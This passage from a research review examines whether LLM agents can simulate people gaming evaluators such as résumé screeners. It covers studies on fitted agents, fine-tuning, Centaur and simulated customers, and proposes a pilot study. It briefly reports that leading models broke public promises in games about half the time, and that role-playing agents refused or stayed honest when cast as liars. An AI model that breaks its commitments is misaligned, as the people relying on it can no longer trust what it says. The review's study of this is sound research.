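Win rates can't show why the models learned faster, so Wang and colleagues searched for programs that could predict players' moves. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites a program and the software keeps the best versions. The search started with a program that gives every move a one-third chance. It favored simple programs that accurately predicted a player's next move in games the researchers hadn't used to fit them. For people and for each model, the researchers then picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

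All the chosen programs combine two kinds of learning. They record how well each move has paid, and they keep a model of the opponent to predict what it will do next. The programs differ most in the size of that opponent model:

- The program for people has three entries, for how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors.
- The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash have nine, for how often each move has followed each other move.
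- The program for GPT-5.1 has 27, for how often each move has followed each sequence of two moves.

The smallest model is useless against the bot that cycles through the three moves, because it shows only that the bot plays each move a third of the time. The model with nine entries soon shows that paper usually follows rock.

The program for people can still learn to beat this bot, because it also records how well each of its moves scored after each combination of previous moves. After winning a few times with scissors when the bot had just played rock, it will play scissors more often in that situation. But it learns only about the move it made, while the programs for the LLMs also use the opponent's move to work out what their other moves would have scored, and learn from those too.

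Wang and colleagues attribute the stronger LLMs' higher win rates to their larger models of their opponents. For evaluators, the second difference may matter just as much. An applicant sees the score for the résumé she sent, but not what another version would have scored. LLM agents would also lack this information, which helps them learn faster, unless the evaluator lets people test many versions, as the GPT-4 grader in Taiwan did.

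#### How fair the comparison was

Before each move, the models received a written record of every previous round, whereas people saw only the latest result and had to remember the rest. This large advantage may explain some of the difference in speed. Most job applicants don't keep a record of 300 applications either, but a test-preparation company might.

People had a smaller advantage in knowing that each bot's strategy was fixed. The models' prompt didn't include this information, though it did include an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy.

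The programs are also only hypotheses about how people and models choose, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The programs describe the average person, which can hide large differences between individuals. If half the players found the pattern at once and half never did, the average would still look as if people learn only part of it. An operator would want to know about the quickest players, since others can copy them.

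The programs for Gemini and GPT-5.1 each predicted the other model's moves well, but they predicted people's moves less well, and the program for people predicted the models' moves less well. So an operator who repeats a simulation with a second company's model and gets the same answer has learned little about whether people would behave that way.

This comparison will also go out of date quickly. In an earlier study with ten-round games, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people. The models tested in late 2025 did better than people, and newer models may have widened that lead. A modeller who had measured GPT-4's shortfall and sped up the simulated agents to compensate would now be correcting in the wrong direction.

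### Why early exploits mislead about timing

A strong model's speed helps an operator who wants a list of weaknesses. The model may even find patterns that most people would miss, as with bots 5 and 6. But its speed becomes a problem when the operator uses the simulation to predict when people will find those weaknesses.

In a made-up example, a simulated applicant needs 20 submissions to find a trick that would take a typical person 60. Someone who applies for two jobs a month that use the same screener would need two and a half years, and would probably have found a job by then. But if 60 applicants post their results on a forum, they could collect the same information in a day. A forecast based on the simulation's 20 rounds could therefore be far too early or far too late, depending on how often people apply and how much they share, neither of which is a property of the model.

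Simulations may also misjudge how many people would game an evaluator. Players of rock-paper-scissors are supposed to exploit their opponent, but people may hold back against an employer or a teacher. Agents that run on the same model also tend to reach similar conclusions at similar times, so the share who game the evaluator in a simulation might jump from almost nobody to almost everybody within a few rounds. Among people, that share would probably rise more slowly and might level off well below 100%.

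#### Gaming that does not work

Simulated populations can also contain too little gaming, because people often try to game systems even when it can't help them. For example, in a school-choice method called deferred acceptance, students rank schools, and each school provisionally keeps its best applicants so far and rejects the rest. Rejected students then apply to their next choice, and the process repeats. Students can't do better by lying about their preferences in the standard version, but many people in laboratory experiments lie anyway because they don't recognise this or don't trust the system.

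*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested matching mechanisms with LLM agents in scenarios framed as school admissions, nursery places or jobs. The agents reported their preferences truthfully at substantially higher rates than people had in comparable experiments. An education authority that simulated its admissions system with these agents would therefore underestimate how often real applicants misreport their preferences.

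The agents were also more truthful than people under a modified version of the method, which students can sometimes manipulate successfully. People in experiments have still shown high levels of honesty under that version. How often people lie evidently doesn't depend only on whether lying benefits them, so a best-response calculation could mispredict their behavior under both versions.

Failed attempts to game an evaluator still matter to its operator. In Kenya, most of the changes people made under a secret scoring rule were in a direction the rule didn't reward, but they altered the data. A family that hides its real first choice can lose a school place it would have got. LLM agents that understand the rules will make these mistakes less often than people do, so a simulation built from them would miss the harm.

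#### Comparing evaluators instead of predicting dates

Strong models and people did well against broadly the same bots. Both did best against the simplest fixed bots, failed against bot 7 and struggled with the bots that adapted. An operator might therefore use LLM agents to choose between two versions of an evaluator, even if the agents' speed doesn't match people's. In Kenya, too, the fitted model was much better at ranking scoring rules than at predicting how much damage gaming would do.

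A strong model could exploit bots 5 and 6, but against most people both were about as safe as bot 7. An operator who ranked evaluators by how often GPT-5.1 beat them might therefore reject one that few people could game and choose a replacement that is worse at measuring quality. A small pilot with human players, limited to the versions where the choice is close, could catch that mistake.

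## Agents fitted to human behaviour

A pilot with human players can do more than check a simulation afterwards. The modeller can also use the players' choices to build the agents, in the hope that the agents will then behave like people in situations nobody has tried. There are three main methods:

- Persona conditioning adds a description of a person to the prompt, based on survey answers, past purchases or similar data.
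- Fine-tuning continues an LLM's training on records of human choices, which changes the model itself.
- Instruction selection leaves the model unchanged. The modeller writes a set of candidate instructions and keeps the mixture that best reproduces how people played a known game.

Personas are simple to set up, but a description can leave out what matters. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared customers who used Amazon's shopping assistant with LLM "digital twins" built to match them. The twins came fairly close but differed in important ways. Gaming is probably harder to simulate. In the Kenyan experiment, people's answers to background questions explained very little of the variation in how easy they found gaming, so a persona built from those answers would miss most of it.

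### From one game to 883,320

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) used instruction selection. They started with the 11–20 money request game, where asking for one shekel less than the other player earns a bonus. With no extra instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 shekels 87% of the time, while 12% of the 108 students in the original experiment did so.

1. Manning and Horton wrote ten instructions, most of which told the model how many steps ahead to think.
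2. GPT-4o played the game 100 times with each instruction.
3. Software found the mixture of instructions that best matched the students. If P is the distribution of the students' requests and Qᵢ is the distribution that instruction i produces, the software picks weights wᵢ that bring the sum of wᵢQᵢ as close as possible to P. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.
4. Agents with this mixture played two variants of the game that students had also played. This tested whether the match would carry over.

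Thinking one to three steps ahead got 47% of the weight, and varying between zero and five steps got 34%. The table shows the distance from the students' choices as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Game | Unmodified GPT-4o | Fitted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original, used for fitting | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| Variant where asking for less costs almost nothing | 0.93 | 0.15 |
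| Variant where 20 also earns the bonus against 11 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The variants matter because it is easy to match a single game. Manning and Horton also tried a mixture of agents that each always pick a particular number. It matched the original game perfectly but did worse than unmodified GPT-4o on both variants. Similarly, an instruction to "add three skills" might match the data from one résumé screener but be useless for another that ignores skills, while "exaggerate when nobody can check" might work for both.

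#### The preregistered test

Manning and Horton then defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the bonus and the rule for winning it. In one, players pick a number from 5 to 14 and both get a bonus if their numbers differ by exactly 6. The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and registered the agents' predictions and the analysis before collecting human data. After exclusions, the data covered 4,249 people, who had each played one of 1,490 games.

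| Compared with | Probability the fitted agents gave to people's actual choices |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-4o | 1.54 times as high |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 times as high |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times as high |
| Uniform guess | 1.22 times as high |

The cognitive hierarchy model resembles level-k reasoning, except that each player expects a mix of less sophisticated opponents. Manning and Horton added the comparison with this model after preregistration, using a standard setting from earlier research.

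Comparing the last row with the others by dividing their ratios shows that unmodified GPT-4o, the cognitive hierarchy model and the equilibrium all did worse than giving every number the same probability. This measure heavily penalises confident mistakes, and the fitted agents gained partly by being less confident. But they also learned something about people, since about 24% of participants chose the number to which the agents gave the highest probability, compared with roughly 9% expected by chance.

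These results are impressive for agents fitted to 108 students, but each person played once, so they are no guide to adaptation.

### Fine-tuning on answers and clicks

Fine-tuning usually requires far more data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. They trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. A lower distance again means a closer match to the human answers.

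| Source of answers | Distance |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 |
| Uniform guess | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning | 0.151 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.125 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen matched human answers no better than a uniform guess. Fine-tuning reduced its distance from the human answers by 26%, to 13% below GPT-4o's. This closed about two-thirds of the gap between Qwen's original distance and that of resampled human answers, which is the practical limit.

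But its accuracy for individuals fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. The two results are compatible. Suppose a third of people answer 2 on a seven-point scale, a third answer 4 and a third answer 6. A model that always predicts 4 is wrong by 1.33 points on average. A model that picks 2, 4 or 6 at random with equal probability is wrong by 1.78, but only this model reproduces the group's distribution of answers. An operator needs this second kind of model to estimate prevalence.

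In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) set models the harder task of predicting the exact next action in 31,865 real Amazon shopping sessions. The best unmodified model, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86% of the time. Training a small Qwen model on other sessions, with LLM-written explanations of the shoppers' actions, raised its accuracy from 4.25% to 17.26%. The test is strict, because a search counts as correct only if the words match exactly.

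Unmodified models bought too often, whereas people bought something in only 14% of sessions. The models also rarely corrected a search. One shopper who had typed "tee conector" searched again with the right spelling, but Claude clicked on a product. Lu and colleagues suspect this happens because developers train and test models on completing tasks. A simulated applicant with the same habit might keep revising a résumé long after a person would have given up.

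### Centaur and the problem of running alone

Lu and colleagues gave the model the shopper's real history before every prediction, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. In a simulation, an agent's history consists of its own earlier choices, so mistakes can accumulate. This difference is central to the dispute over Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments.

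Centaur is very good at predicting the next choice. It gave a typical probability of 64% to the choices of people it hadn't been trained on, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models (all converted from the reported log scores). It also beat Llama on new cover stories and on logic problems, which were absent from its training data.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur continue from its own earlier choices. In one task, one of two options pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama adapted more realistically, although it was worse at predicting individual choices. The benchmark for this task was a standard learning model rather than people, but Centaur also made far more errors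 than people in a card-sorting test where the rule changes.

A program that predicts a person's choices well can still simulate that person badly. Suppose someone sends ten honest résumés and then ten padded ones. A program that predicts "same as last time" gets 18 of the last 19 right, missing only the switch to padding, which is the choice an operator most wants to predict. If the program runs on its own output after an honest start, it never pads a résumé.

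Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur alone on three tasks and reported human-like behaviour. Both teams used a task in which people choose between two slot machines and explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and an overall measure of exploration. Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed from turn to turn and found a poor match. Centaur may therefore reproduce people's averages but not how they adapt.

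### Simulated customers against real ones

Two studies from 2026 compared simulated customers with real people who played the same role. Both used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The best simulator scored 76.0 on their 100-point index of resemblance to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start and rarely complained about errors.

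Fine-tuning did not guarantee realism. Four models that developers had trained to act like users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the best general models. They were mostly small and apparently trained on other kinds of data, so the scores suggest that this training may transfer poorly more than that fine-tuning itself fails. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a more favourable result by Naous and colleagues, whose models trained on real users' conversations exposed weaknesses that cooperative simulators had not revealed.

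*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model behind the simulated customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. On tasks where simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time, US participants succeeded 39.0% of the time. On tasks where simulated customers always failed, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the researchers sorted the tasks by simulated results from only five runs.

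The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. Its average error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An operator who checked only the overall match could miss this difference.

### Whether fitting can supply human error

Teo doubts that fitting can make LLM agents play strategic games as people do. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo writes a human choice as the textbook choice plus a deviation, δ, caused by people's limited ability to calculate. An LLM retrieves the textbook answer to a famous game from its training data, so its δ is about zero. In an unfamiliar game it also deviates, but differently from people.

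If this means that fitted agents can't reproduce human deviations, Manning and Horton's results are strong evidence against it. Their agents came close to the students' choices in the original game. They also predicted people's choices better than the equilibrium did in a large sample of games that were almost certainly not in GPT-4o's training data.

Teo responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that a model told to reason like a person is only copying examples of people doing so. That may be right about how the model works, but an operator mainly needs the model's choices to match people's. The cause matters when conditions change, because a copied pattern may not change as a person's behaviour would. Teo therefore proposes checking whether the deviation persists after rewording, and whether each choice depends on the one before it, as it does in people. Manning and Horton's single-round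 games can't show whether choices depend on earlier ones, but Centaur's failure to adapt gives some support to Teo's view on this point.

### Too honest to cheat

None of these tests appears to isolate cheating for real stakes, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Manning and Horton's players could choose any number the rules allowed, and the τ-bench customers were acting out instructions. Some of the experiments used to train Centaur or Kolluri and colleagues' models may have involved lying for money, but the main results don't show them separately.

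People cheat often, though usually not as much as they could. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a meta-study that found cheating rates of about 50% in common laboratory tasks, and two studies in which only 2.5% and 3.5% of people lied as much as they could. It also cites evidence that people are more dishonest with machines than with people, which is another reason not to rely on data about human recruiters.

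LLMs are not reliably honest either. According to *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), leading models broke their public promises 56.6% of the time in a set of games. This rate is not directly comparable to the human figure, though the two look close, because breaking a promise in a game is different from misreporting a result for money. No published study appears to have given people and LLMs the same opportunity to cheat for real stakes.

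Some simulated populations may still cheat too little. Developers train LLMs to refuse requests for dishonest or harmful help, and this training can carry over when the model plays a dishonest person. Suppose 30 of 100 real applicants would lie, and the model refuses half the time when its role calls for lying. The simulation then has 15 liars. Discarding the refusals leaves 15 liars out of 85 applicants, or about 18%, which is still far too low. A model may also stay in the role but choose the honest option, which is harder to notice than a refusal. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning made LLMs more honest in moral dilemmas, so turning reasoning on or off could also change the forecast.

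Selecting instructions can't make simulated agents cheat as often as real people if every candidate instruction produces too little cheating. A mixture's cheating rate is a weighted average of the rates its instructions produce, so if the highest of those rates is 20%, no set of weights can match a population in which 30% cheat. Fine-tuning on records of real cheating could raise that limit because it changes the model, but someone has to collect the records first.

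Simulated students have a similar problem. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring LLM-based Student Simulation for Metacognitive Cultivation* that LLMs trained to give correct answers struggle to show real confusion. One agent playing an easily distracted student talked about its study strategies. An LLM judge rated its realism 7 out of 10, while human experts rated it 4. A modeller who asks another LLM whether simulated cheaters are realistic may get an equally generous answer.

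### Predicting how people will game a second evaluator

An operator could test fitted agents directly by fitting them to how people behave with one evaluator, then using them to predict how people will game another. For example, the first evaluator might give points for each skill an applicant lists, and the second might also ask a follow-up question about each one.

1. Recruit 400 people, measure their skills in a supervised test, and assign half to each screener at random. Everyone applies for the same invented job five times, sees each score, and earns more for higher scores. A claimed skill that the test contradicts counts as gaming.
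2. Run the group with screener A and fit the agents to its data alone. Check that at least one instruction produces more cheating than people do.
3. Let the agents face screener B without any human histories. Register which tricks they find, how many use each one, and how this changes over the five rounds.
4. Run the group with screener B and compare.

The pilot should tell participants that their claims must be true, as a real application would. It should also vary the payment at random, because a small prize may not tempt people as much as a job would.

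The forecast also needs something to beat. These figures are invented:

| Source | Share who claim a false skill to screener B |
|---|---|
| Unmodified agents | 3% |
| Same share as with screener A | 30% |
| Fitted agents | 15% |
| People in the pilot | 12% |

With 200 people, the pilot's figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so it is consistent with the fitted agents' forecast but not with the other two. Reusing the share from screener A is an important benchmark because it requires no simulation, and it can be hard to beat. Manning and Horton tested their agents on three close copies of the student games with new players. In one of them, the original students' choices predicted the new players' choices better than the agents did.

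Keeping the job and the payments the same should help. When Kolluri and colleagues trained a model on some conditions of an experiment and tested it on others, its distance from the human answers fell by 71%, compared with 26% to 30% for entirely new experiments. They found that the benefit levelled off with data from about 10% of participants, an average of roughly 190 people per experiment. But the model was learning from 170 experiments at once, so a single pilot of that size may not be enough.

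One pair of screeners also tests the method only once. Manning and Horton show that, with a few people per game, precision depends mainly on the number of games, and about three people per game were enough in their study. To learn how far to trust fitted agents in general, an operator could split the second group across 50 versions of screener B, with four people facing each.
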